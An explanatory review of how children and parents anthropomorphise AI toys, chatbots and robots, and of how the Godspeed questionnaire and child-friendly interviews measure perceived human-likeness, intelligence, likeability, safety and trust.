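# How children and parents anthropomorphise conversational AI, and what it does to perceived intelligence, likeability, safety and trust

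## What it means to treat an AI helper as human-like

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings, intentions or awareness, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphise pets, gods and computers, and psychologists were studying the habit long before computers could hold a conversation. It has become a more practical subject with the spread of conversational agents, which are systems that people talk or write to in ordinary language. These include smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some toys now contain them. A child's idea of what such an agent is may affect how much the child likes it, believes it and depends on it, and the child's parent may have a quite different idea.

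In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three soft toys that run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One boy, whom they call Logan, decided that his group's toy was evil and asked it if it was. The toy replied that it was "fun". Logan asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and the toy answered, "You got me there."

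Logan was crediting the toy with intentions and a motive for hiding them. In the same sessions, Ivy asked a toy whether it liked swimming and was astonished to learn that it couldn't ("You can't swim?"), as if she had assumed it had a body. Elias tickled a toy's toes and wished that it would laugh. Logan was also uneasy about how much the toy knew: "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12." Feelings came up most clearly among younger children. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a five-year-old who told a toy of the same brand "I love you" and got a "friendly reminder" to follow the guidelines in reply.

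A child can make one of these attributions without the rest. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, asked about them separately, with a questionnaire on perceiving, feeling, wanting, imagining and knowing. Their 23 children, aged 5 and 6, made up stories with a parent and with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on the language model GPT-4. Overall, the children credited the parent with more of a mind than Fluffo, but they rated Fluffo relatively high on perceiving and knowing. The study can't address Logan's worry, because answers on wanting and intending were missing for more than half the children and the team dropped that scale.

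It is also hard to tell whether children believe a toy is human-like or are only pretending. The Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children with a toy, saw them hug and kiss it, and heard one suggest a game of hide-and-seek. One of the researchers, Emily Goodacre, cautioned that this might be vivid imagination. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *If My Toy Could Talk*, a larger study in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 built chatbot versions of their own toys with a tool called ToyTalk. The study collected more than 1,500 messages in which the children tested the result. Some were factual ("What is the largest dinosaur?"), and some read like make-believe ("Can you eat fried worms?"). About a third of the children asked something like "Do you like me?" or "Do you trust me?" Xiao and colleagues concede that such logs do not directly show how the children understood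 the toy. To find that out, researchers have to ask, and many use rating scales such as the Godspeed questionnaire, a 2009 set designed for rating robots.

### Three causes of anthropomorphism

*On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, offers a theory of why people anthropomorphise often but not always. One of its three factors concerns what people know, and the other two concern what they want.

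They call the part about knowledge *elicited agent knowledge*. People understand human beings best, so when they meet something unfamiliar they draw on what they know of humans, and they do so more readily when the thing resembles one. Eyes or a voice can be enough to bring a human to mind, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research. Fluffo had both, along with an expressive face, and it greeted each child by name and asked about favourite foods. Features like these are called human-like cues when a designer adds them to make an agent seem more human. Human-likeness is how human the agent seems to the person rating it.

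*Effectance motivation* is people's wish to understand and predict the things they deal with. Treating something as a creature with moods and plans is one way to guess what it will do next, so people should anthropomorphise a confusing object more than a reliable one. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. When they made nonhuman agents seem less predictable, people anthropomorphised them more.

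Something similar happened in Dangol and colleagues' sessions. A girl called Nina asked a toy for a story and got silence, or else a stock question about what she would like to do today. She shook it and asked, "Are you awake now?" Sleep is a reasonable guess here, since it accounts for the silence and suggests a remedy. The manufacturer had also planted the idea, because the command that switches the toy off is "go to sleep". (A child in the Cambridge study who told the toy that it was bedtime learned that it did not sleep, as Spichak (2026) reports.)

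If unpredictability encourages anthropomorphism, chatbots should provoke more of it than voice assistants do. In the Digital Wellness Lab's *Key Takeaways from Our 2024 Pulse Survey on Voice Assistants & GenAI* (2024), a survey of parents of 3- to 12-year-olds, 65% agreed that voice assistants behave predictably, but only 49% agreed that generative AI does. However, Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, cite a study in which people who used a text chatbot more, and knew it better, saw it as more human-like. Familiarity should make an agent easier to predict and so weaken the motive to anthropomorphise it. Perhaps people used the chatbot more because they found it human-like.

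The remaining factor is *sociality motivation*, the wish for company. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people who lack connection to other humans will look for it elsewhere. Ivy asked her toy for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none. She wanted it to have one "so it can talk to us whenever they want." The ToyTalk children wanted a similar kind of companion. Of the 71 whose designs Xiao and colleagues analysed, 48 asked for a warm character, using words such as kind, friendly or caring, and few asked for a clever one.

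Loneliness is associated with AI use among older children. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Among children who had talked to AI about their feelings or personal problems, a quarter said that it sometimes understood them better than most people do. These findings fit the theory but support it only weakly. Common Sense Media points out that lonely children may turn to AI or that heavy use may displace healthier ways of coping, and using a chatbot is different from thinking it has a mind.

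### Why children are a special case

Younger children tend to ascribe richer mental states to robots and voice agents than older children do, according to earlier research summarised by Kim and colleagues. The oldest explanation comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who in the 1920s asked children whether things like the sun, a candle or a bicycle were alive, and why. *The Child's Conception of the World* describes four stages. At first, children consider a thing alive if it is active or useful, so a candle can be alive while it gives light. Next, they consider anything that moves alive. Then they count only things that move by themselves, which includes the wind but not a bicycle, because somebody has to pedal it. In the last stage, which Piaget placed at about eleven or twelve, they count only animals, or animals and plants.

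A talking toy passes Piaget's early tests for life because it is active and answers without anyone visibly operating it. It fails only the last test, so on his account a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old could watch the same toy do the same things and disagree about whether it is alive.

Later psychologists thought that he had underestimated young children. Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman (1988) showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues and wheeled vehicles and asked which could go up a hill by themselves. The children mostly answered correctly. Preschoolers evidently know a good deal about what separates animals from objects, at least when the object is a statue. A machine that can hold a conversation is harder to classify, because it has some properties that normally only living things have.

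Children also differ from adults in their *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel, including beliefs that the child knows to be false. Most children pass the standard tests at around four or five. A child who understands minds better also has more to attribute to a toy, so this understanding won't necessarily stop the child from seeing a mind in it. Logan's question about evil depended on theory of mind, because he had worked out that an evil person would have a reason to deny being evil. Kim and colleagues found a hint of the same reasoning in brain recordings. Among the 18 children with usable data, those who credited Fluffo with more perception showed more activity, when alone with it, in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people use for thinking about other minds. The sample is tiny, and the correlation could easily disappear in a larger one.

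Children seem to place machines on a gradient between the living and the non-living, and the place depends on which property is in question, so it makes little sense to ask whether a child thinks the agent is a person or a thing. The five- and six-year-olds placed Fluffo below a parent overall, yet thought it fairly good at perceiving and knowing. Logan wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note, using a person's pronoun to describe a machine's limitation. Animacy, meaning how alive an agent seems, is therefore worth measuring separately from human-likeness, since something can be alive without being very human, as a cat is.

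Nearly half of the parents in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey thought their child believed the voice assistant had thoughts and emotions, and similar beliefs were stronger among younger children. These answers are parents' guesses about what their children believe, and parents may read too much into a "please" or a "thank you".

### From scripted answers to generated talk

Much of the research on children and talking machines predates language models. Xiao and colleagues describe Hello Barbie, a talking doll from Mattel that used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 lines written and recorded in advance. Earlier smart speakers could also handle only a limited range of requests and responses.

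A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can produce a life story that nobody planned. One ToyTalk child made a shark that worked at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When asked where the owner was, the shark said he was in his office, counting his treasure. The child then asked whether the shark was off work. Hello Barbie could also claim a favourite colour, but it could not keep answering questions about its day for as long as a child wanted to ask.

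Newer conversational AI is not smoother than older voice assistants in every respect. The toys that Dangol and colleagues tested talked over the children, lost track of the conversation and fell back on stock questions. Two of the boys preferred Alexa, saying it interrupted less and responded faster. Evidence from smart speakers is still relevant to chatbots, but we can't assume that findings about one apply to the other.

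Many children now use the newer kind. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used some form of AI, and 58% had used a chatbot. The same organisation's October survey, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), put the figure lower, at nearly half. That survey was about media use and enjoyment and reported AI use in free time, so it may have missed some use for homework. Even so, 36% of nine-year-olds in it had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

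### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is the belief or feeling that an agent will be correct, helpful or well meaning. Reliance is acting on what it says. Over-reliance is relying on it when it is wrong, or relying on it more than its abilities or the person's interests warrant.

Suppose a child asks a chatbot for 16 × 17, as one did in ToyTalk, and it answers 262 instead of 272. If the child believes the answer but still works the sum out on paper, the child has trusted the chatbot without relying on it. A child who suspects a mistake but is in a hurry and copies 262 into the homework has relied on it without much trust. This is also over-reliance, because the answer was wrong. Copying a correct answer might still count as over-reliance if the homework was meant to teach long multiplication.

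A child may distrust a toy because it seems broken or because it seems to be lying, and anthropomorphism matters more to the second kind of distrust. When a ToyTalk character wrongly denied that the caterpillar in the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* had eaten on Thursday, the child answered "you're lying ... tell me the truth" and went on asking about other days. Only something with intentions can lie, so the accusation treats the toy as human-like while also expressing distrust. Xiao and colleagues interpret the further questions as the child retesting the toy against a story the class had been working on, rather than continuing to rely on it.

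Survey answers suggest that outside the classroom, too, young people's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. Only 35% of Common Sense Media's 9- to 17-year-olds rejected the statement that AI can tell true from false, so many may trust it too much. Yet doubts do not necessarily stop young people from relying on AI. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), students are aware that AI can threaten learning, but 70% use it for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those users do so in ways that hand over some of the thinking. Among the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI for homework every day, 28% find it hard to start or finish their homework without it.

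## How the Godspeed questionnaire scores an agent

To find out whether human-likeness makes an agent seem cleverer, nicer or safer, researchers need to measure each of those impressions. Robot builders used to invent their own questions and sometimes asked only one, such as a nine-point rating from "mechanical" to "humanlike". In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) objected that nobody had checked whether most of these questionnaires worked, and that laboratories using different questions could not compare their results. They argued that psychologists had as much reason to doubt an engineer's untested questionnaire as an engineer would have to doubt a psychologist's untested voltmeter.

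Their remedy was a set of five short scales, which they called Godspeed because they hoped it would help robot builders on their way. Bartneck and colleagues chose the five concepts because they needed them in their own research, rather than from a theory of how people perceive robots. They suspected that the concepts were related, since a human-like and intelligent robot would probably seem more alive and perhaps more likeable, but nobody could test that without a way to measure each one.

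### The word pairs

Every item is a semantic differential, a rating between two opposite words. For example, the rater circles a number from 1 (machinelike) to 5 (humanlike). On the official form, which Bartneck keeps on his website, the instruction for four of the scales is "Please rate your impression of the robot on these scales." For perceived safety, it is "Please rate your emotional state on these scales."

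| Scale | Word pairs (1 on the left, 5 on the right) | Cronbach's alpha in the 2009 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, moving rigidly/moving elegantly | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Animacy | dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive, apathetic/responsive | 0.70 |
| Likeability | dislike/like, unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant, awful/nice | 0.84 to 0.92 |
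| Perceived intelligence | incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent, foolish/sensible | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Perceived safety | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm, quiescent/surprised | none for these pairs |

Most of the pairs come from older questionnaires. The likeability and intelligence items were already word pairs. The animacy items came from a study in which people rated a machine on single words, such as "responsive", so Bartneck and colleagues added opposites. They wanted one format throughout so that raters would make fewer mistakes. They also cited evidence that word pairs reduce acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement.

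Some words have no clear opposite. "Friendly" has an obvious one, but a talking toy can be both machinelike and humanlike. Bartneck and colleagues defended their format with an earlier study in which ratings of human-likeness and machine-likeness had a correlation of −0.23. This is weak support, because the correlation should be much closer to −1 if the two words were opposites, and at −0.23 either rating accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, also doubt that the two words are opposites, and add that such pairs can be hard to answer.

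### From answers to a score

A rater's score on a scale is the mean of their answers to its items. Before averaging, the researcher reverses any item that runs in the opposite direction from the others, replacing an answer $x$ on a 1-to-5 item with $6 - x$.

Suppose someone who has just tried a chatbot circles 4 for anxious/relaxed, 5 for agitated/calm and 2 for quiescent/surprised. "Quiescent" means still, so the calm end of this pair is on the left and the 2 becomes a 4. The score for perceived safety is (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.33. Without the reversal, it would be 3.67.

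This mistake is easy to make because versions of the questionnaire differ. In the 2009 paper, only the surprise item needs reversing. Bartneck's web form has "calm" on the left and "agitated" on the right, so two of its three safety items need reversing. In the comments under the form, several users report that some safety items correlate negatively with the rest, and Bartneck eventually confirms that some need reverse coding.

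The resulting score is useful only for comparison, because nobody can establish how human-like a robot really is, and raters' culture, personality and experience with robots all affect their answers. Bartneck and colleagues therefore advised developers to compare scores for different versions of a robot and not to treat any score as absolute. A single score of 3.8 for a chatbot means little, but a parent's 3.8 and a child's 4.6 for the same chatbot at least suggest a difference, provided that both understood the words. The researchers also expected ratings to drift as people got used to robots, so the same experiment would probably give different results twenty years later. This is a reason not to compare a chatbot's score today with a robot's from 2012.

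### Cronbach's alpha

Before averaging the items, a researcher should check that they belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a scale vary together across raters:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the raters' total scores. If raters who score one item high also score the others high, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances. The fraction is then small and alpha is close to 1.

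If three items each have variance 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances, 3 + 2(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 6. Alpha is then 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75, just above the usual minimum of 0.7.

If the third item runs the other way and nobody reverses its scores, its covariance with each of the other two becomes −0.5, while those two still have a covariance of 0.5 with each other. The variance of the total falls to 3 + 2(0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 2, and alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/2) = −0.75, even though the raters felt the same in both cases. A clearly negative alpha usually means that an item is scored in the wrong direction.

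In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 adults talk with GPT-3.5 as a text chatbot, as a voice and as a robot called Pepper. The perceived safety scale had an alpha of −0.27, which rose to an acceptable 0.72 after they reversed the surprise item. They still dropped the scale because they thought its three items, which measured being relaxed, calm and still, were a poor match for the idea of safety.

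Alpha can also mislead, because it rises when a scale has more items or when items repeat each other. With the same covariances of 0.5, two items give an alpha of 0.67 and five give 0.83. In *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng asked 118 English speakers to pick out synonyms from a list of 44 words, and 93% matched "natural" with "lifelike". Both words are in the anthropomorphism scale, so fake/natural and artificial/lifelike are nearly the same question. Some of that scale's high alpha may come from people giving the same answer twice.

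Nor does a high alpha prove that the items measure one thing. Tarlan and Erdal (2024), in *'How Can I Assist You Today?'*, asked ten students to rate a small robot called Nao and an on-screen avatar called Jack, both running on GPT-3. Across all twenty items, alpha was 0.84 for Nao and 0.83 for Jack, which Tarlan and Erdal considered sufficient. For the animacy items alone, it was 0.30 and 0.38. With twenty items, an average correlation of only about 0.2 is enough for an alpha of 0.84, so the overall figure can look healthy while one of the scales inside it is failing. (With ten raters, none of these figures is very stable.)

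### The trouble with perceived safety

The safety scale has good evidence behind it for one purpose, measuring whether a moving machine unnerves people. Two of its creators had studied people's reactions to industrial robot arms. In the 2009 study, 16 people watched an arm make twelve movements at three speeds. The faster it moved, the more anxious, agitated and surprised they felt. In earlier experiments, answers to an agree-or-disagree version of the same questions also tracked physiological signals.

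Kim, Lee and Mutlu's trouble with the scale was therefore not mainly poor consistency. In the 2009 data, the relaxed and calm items correlated at 0.84, and the surprise item correlated with them at −0.71 and −0.73. If the three items had equal variances, alpha would be about 0.91 with the surprise item reversed and about −1 without the reversal. The items are consistent with each other when the robot being rated is a moving arm.

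The weak point is the assumption that people feel tense when something is dangerous. That is reasonable for a heavy robot arm that might hit them, but a user may feel calm while a chatbot gives bad advice or compromises their privacy. A child who confides in a toy that records the conversation could give it the top score. So could a parent who enjoyed chatting with a bot but would never leave a six-year-old alone with it, because raters are asked only how they feel. A soothing manner would raise the score regardless of the quality of the advice.

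The surprise item lowers the safety score even when the surprise is pleasant, as when a rater is astonished at how good a chatbot's answer is.

Some researchers have changed or dropped the perceived safety scale. Scheunemann and colleagues found that the surprise item ran in the opposite direction to the other two and deleted it instead of reversing it. Tarlan and Erdal left out the whole scale as irrelevant to their agents. Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) omitted it in *Humans vs. Robots* because their participants only watched videos of human and robotic hands. *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) reviewed how the questionnaire had performed since its publication and, according to Tarlan and Erdal, found good reliability and validity for every scale except perceived safety.

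### Whether five scales measure five things

The 2009 paper gave alphas but no factor analysis. Factor analysis is a way of sorting items into groups according to which answers rise and fall together. It is the standard check that items written for two concepts do not in fact measure one. The lack of it is the main reason why reviewers gave the questionnaire only 23% in the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale*, an entry in George Mason University's catalogue of measures for human-robot interaction. (Their arithmetic is puzzling, since four of the thirteen boxes on the checklist have ticks, which makes 31%. They also mark the origin of the items as undiscussed, although Bartneck and colleagues did trace each scale to its sources.)

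The anthropomorphism and animacy scales share an item, artificial/lifelike. Bartneck and colleagues thought this natural, since being alive is part of being human-like, but they advised anyone using both scales to check the correlation between them. The shared item does little harm by itself. If all the other items were completely unrelated, and all items had the same variance, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two scores.

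Researchers found much higher correlations. Ho and MacDorman (2017), in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, recall that scores for anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability in their 2010 study correlated with one another at between 0.67 and 0.89. They suspect that the scales may not measure distinct concepts, because people tend to associate humanness with other good qualities. Spatola and colleagues also blame the layout. Many of the pairs set a bad word against a good one, so a person who likes the agent can circle 4s and 5s down the page without thinking much about "organic" or "responsible".

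Later factor analyses support some of the scales better than others. Scheunemann and colleagues summarise one from 2017, with 215 participants, in which the likeability and intelligence items mostly formed separate groups, but several anthropomorphism items fitted better with animacy, and vice versa. Two of the three safety items grouped together, and the third went with animacy. In *Factor Analysis of the Polish Version of Godspeed Questionnaire (Gqs)*, Sobecki and colleagues gave a translation to 195 people and found four factors instead of five, with animacy missing.

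It seems fair to treat intelligence and likeability as separate ratings, and to be sceptical when a study reports different results for anthropomorphism and animacy. If the only evidence that human-like agents are more likeable is that the same people gave high marks for both anthropomorphism and likeability, some of the connection may come from the questionnaire itself. Evidence is better when researchers make two versions of an agent, one more human-like than the other, and have different people rate each.

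In reply to Ho and MacDorman, Weiss and Bartneck (2015) pointed out in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* that the raters in the 2010 study had seen only video clips of robots and computer-animated characters, whereas Bartneck had designed the questionnaire for real robots. They also cited a study in which the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale and two others appeared to measure the same concept. The objection about video clips also raises a problem for using Godspeed on chatbots. If a test on filmed robots is weak evidence about the questionnaire, then good results with physical robots are weak evidence of how it works for an agent that is only text on a screen.

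### Rival scales for adults

The best-known alternative is the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), which grew out of the 2017 factor analysis. It has 18 words, six each for warmth (happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional), competence (including "reliable" and "knowledgeable") and discomfort (including "scary" and "awkward"). Raters indicate how closely each word fits, so they don't have to decide whether "machinelike" is the opposite of "humanlike". Its developers did the factor analyses that Godspeed lacked, and reviewers rate it 85% in the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024).

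Scheunemann and colleagues compared the two questionnaires. Each of 36 adults played with a small ball-shaped robot three times, filled in both questionnaires after each round, and then chose which version of the robot to meet again. The versions differed only slightly in behaviour. For each scale, the researchers checked whether people chose the version they had scored highest. Warmth and competence predicted the choice best. The sample was small and most participants had a background in computer science, but this kind of test is stronger than alpha because it links the ratings to a decision.

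Spatola and colleagues criticise RoSAS because its three groups account for only about 44% of the variation in answers, below the recommended 60%, and because its developers used pictures of robots. Their own scale, the HRIES, measures sociability, agency, animacy and disturbance. They developed it using pictures, then videos and finally a live robot. Ho and MacDorman offer scales for humanness, attractiveness and eeriness, which they tested on 1,311 students. Their eeriness scale is almost independent of humanness (a correlation of 0.04), which researchers need in order to study why some nearly human faces repel people. Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues offer twenty separate scales for a robot's perceived social intelligence. The safety scale in the HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* (2024) is suitable only for humanoid robots.

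None of these can simply replace Godspeed in research on chatbots. RoSAS has no scale for human-likeness itself, although its items "feeling" and "emotional" come close, and one of Ho and MacDorman's humanness pairs contrasts mechanical with biological movement.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of Godspeed point more to how many people have used it than to its statistics. Bartneck (2023) counts translations into 19 languages. If hundreds of teams ask the same questions, their results can be combined, which isn't possible with a better questionnaire that few people use.

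For a while, scores from different studies were hard to compare. Weiss and Bartneck found 69 studies that had used the scales, but these involved 35 different robots, and only 43 publications gave means and standard deviations, so a proper statistical summary was impossible. Some teams had also changed the five-point format to seven or ten points. A 4 is near the top of a five-point scale but in the middle of a seven-point one, so raw scores from the two formats are not comparable. Weiss and Bartneck warn that anyone who changes the format should check the scale's validity again. In nine studies, participants filled in the questionnaire both before and after meeting the robot, although it is meant to record an impression of a particular robot, which they can hardly have beforehand.

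The hope has been at least partly fulfilled. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* is a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots, all made on Godspeed scales. Combining these results would have been impossible if each laboratory had used its own questions.

The argument holds only if people use the questionnaire unchanged, and Bartneck has not insisted on that. He tells visitors to his website, "Feel free to edit it to your needs."

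### When the robot is a chatbot

The smallest edit to the questionnaire is to change the noun. Kim, Lee and Mutlu replaced "robots" with "agents" and got alphas of 0.89 to 0.93 on the four scales they kept, so adults can evidently answer consistently about things that are not all robots. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) put the agent's name in the items, as in "The Puzzle Master was Artificial versus Lifelike". That experiment also needed a separate questionnaire for trust, which Godspeed does not cover.

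People can misread even the noun that names what they are rating. In a pilot test by Merwin and colleagues, some people who had watched a human hand pointing at boxes took the word "system" in a trust questionnaire to mean the stage set, so the researchers changed it to "arm". Chatbots could cause a similar confusion. Someone rating the ToyTalk shark might score the shark or the program that plays it, and the two could deserve very different marks for "conscious".

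The pair moving rigidly/moving elegantly is harder to adapt. A text chatbot does not move, so a rater who is forced to answer will probably circle the middle option. If that rater gives 4 to the other four items, the score falls from 4 to 3.8 only because the item doesn't apply. Dropping the pair avoids this, but then a chatbot's score is the mean of four items and a robot's is the mean of five. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a study of interactive 3D models for people who are blind or have low vision, used a much shorter questionnaire. It kept nine pairs, including only two each for anthropomorphism, animacy and intelligence, and dropped the movement item and the safety scale.

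Scores on the animacy scale may be inconsistent in a different way. Almost any working chatbot is "interactive" and "responsive", but none is "organic". Tarlan and Erdal's figures for Nao show this pattern, with averages of 4.5 for both interactive and responsive but 2.8 for organic. The mean of 3.9 suggests a fairly lively machine and hides this difference. The same can happen with anthropomorphism, where Nao got 3.7 for "conscious" and only 2.6 for "humanlike". Those two scores are worth reporting separately in research on whether people think a machine has a mind.

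An agent that runs on a language model can also be instructed to aim for high scores. Tarlan and Erdal told theirs that it wanted people to see it as "natural, humanlike, conscious, lifelike, and elegant", which are the high ends of the five anthropomorphism pairs, in order. The experiment compared a robot with an avatar, and both had the same instructions, so the comparison is still valid. But the scores themselves are weak evidence of how human-like people find an ordinary chatbot.

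When a researcher planning a Turkish translation asked Bartneck whether the questionnaire would still be reliable and valid for tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, he answered that anthropomorphism applies to many technologies and added, "Just give it a try". A trial can show whether the items still vary together, but showing that they still measure human-likeness takes more, such as a new factor analysis with chatbots or a check like Scheunemann's of whether the scores predict what people choose. Few six-year-olds know what "apathetic" means, so researchers have had to write versions for children.

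## How children are asked what they think of an agent

Hard words are only one reason why the Godspeed questionnaire does not suit young children. In *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) wrote questions for 7- to 11-year-olds without negations, because children find negative statements hard to rate. They also left out qualifiers such as "a bit". A child who thinks a robot is completely like a friend cannot express that by rating "the robot feels a bit like a friend", since even "applies completely" would mean that it feels only a bit like one.

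Children may also say what they think an adult wants to hear. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a furry red robot called Tega told young children a story in either a flat or an expressive voice. The median answer was 5 out of 5 on whether they liked Tega, whether it helped them learn the story and whether their friends would enjoy reading with it. The answers did not differ between the two voices. Perhaps the voice didn't affect how much the children liked the robot, but a difference would be hard to detect if nearly all the children chose the top answer. To make the top answer less tempting, van Straten and colleagues marked their five answers with bars of increasing height instead of smiley faces, which would have made one end look like the nice answer.

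Children's patience also limits how many questions they can be asked. After the children had practised on statements such as "I like candy", Van Straten's interviewer read out 86 questions, which took about 15 minutes per child. Younger children may not stay focused that long. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017), four of the 26 children, aged 3 to 10, lost focus and did not finish, although the questionnaire had only ten items and took the form of a game.

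### The monster game

In the game, two monsters stated opposite beliefs about an agent, and the child placed a sticker nearer the monster he or she agreed with. Like a semantic differential, this lets the child answer anywhere between two opposites, but it doesn't require reading or thinking in numbers. Because a monster states each view, it should also be easier for the child to disagree than when an adult asks, "Is it clever?"

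Druga and colleagues adapted their ten items from Godspeed to cover trust, intelligence, identity (what sort of thing the agent is), personality and engagement. Godspeed has no scale for trust or engagement, so the results are not Godspeed scores. They piloted the game but did not publish the wording of the items or a Cronbach's alpha, so it is hard to know how well the items worked together.

Twelve of the children were aged 3 or 4, and 14 were aged 6 to 10. Small groups played with one agent for 15 minutes, answered the monsters' questions, then did the same with a second agent. Two of the agents, Alexa and Google Home, were smart speakers. Cozmo, a toy robot with wheels, a lift and expressive eyes on a screen, made garbled sounds instead of talking. Julie, a chatbot on a tablet, could speak and write.

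Most children judged the agents friendly and truthful. They differed more on whether an agent was smarter than they were:

| Age and answer | Alexa | Google Home | Cozmo | Julie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4: smarter than me | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 3–4: neutral | 20% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 3–4: not as smart as me | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 6–10: smarter than me | 100% | 43% | 20% | no data |
| 6–10: neutral | 0% | 57% | 40% | no data |
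| 6–10: not as smart as me | 0% | 0% | 40% | no data |

There are no figures for Julie from the older children because the group became restless and the researchers collected questionnaire answers on Julie from only one session.

These percentages come from very few children, because twelve children each met two of four agents, or about six children per agent. Figures of 20%, 40% and 60% fit a group of five, in which 20% is one child, and 43% and 57% fit three and four children out of seven. If one older child had put the Cozmo sticker somewhere else, the 20% could have become 0% or 40%. The table shows that children disagree about these machines, but the groups are too small to establish that Alexa seems cleverer than Google Home.

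All the older children who rated Alexa said it was smarter than they were, while fewer than half said so of Google Home. But Violet, who was seven and knew a lot about sloths, asked both speakers about them and called Google "a little bit smarter" because only Google Home had an answer. Mia, who was nine and a half, thought that Google Home "probably already is as smart as me" because it could discuss things she already knew. Her remark suggests that a sticker in the middle of the scale could mean "equally smart" as well as "no idea". The youngest children, who had trouble talking with the speakers and the chatbot at all, all gave Google Home a neutral rating, which could have either meaning.

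Because the question was also about the child, a child who feels clever will rate the same speaker lower than one who doesn't. In Godspeed, people rate how intelligent the agent seems, with no mention of themselves.

Interviews with five of the children help explain the answers. Two boys, Gary and Larry, preferred Cozmo because it could move and had "confused eyes, angry eyes, happy eyes", and they said that it had feelings. But older children thought Cozmo was smarter than themselves less often than they did any other agent. They tended to associate being smart with access to information, which Cozmo, a toy bulldozer, lacks and a speaker has. Mia liked Julie best because it was "more like a normal person, she had more feelings". When she challenged one of Julie's odd replies, it answered that it didn't speak Chinese, which she took as the kind of joke a human would make.

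Younger children also asked Alexa its age and favourite colour, as they might ask a new classmate, while older ones asked "Can you open doors?" and "Do you have a phone inside you?" Some thought that two Alexa devices might know different things, and one child advised another to "ask the other Alexa". These children were rating the particular speaker on the table, whereas an adult would probably have been rating Amazon's service.

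### Asking about minds with yes or no

The Attribution of Mental States interview asks about one mental ability at a time instead of using pairs of opposites. Kim and colleagues used it to compare Fluffo with a parent, and *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020) describes it in detail. The child looks at a picture of a person or robot and answers 25 yes/no questions, five each on perceiving, feeling, wanting and intending, imagining, and knowing. Each yes scores one point, so the score for each domain runs from 0 to 5. Interviewing a child about both pictures takes about ten minutes.

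Manzi and colleagues analysed the answers of 144 Italian children aged 5, 7 and 9. Half compared a person with Nao, a robot with legs and hands, and half compared a person with Robovie, a robot with wheels and no hands. The children gave the person an average score of 4.6 per domain and the robots 2.7. Five-year-olds credited the robots with more mental abilities than older children did, and distinguished between the two robots only on perceiving and knowing. Seven- and nine-year-olds rated Nao higher than Robovie in every domain except imagining. The children judged pictures, so we don't know from this study how they would have answered after playing with the robots.

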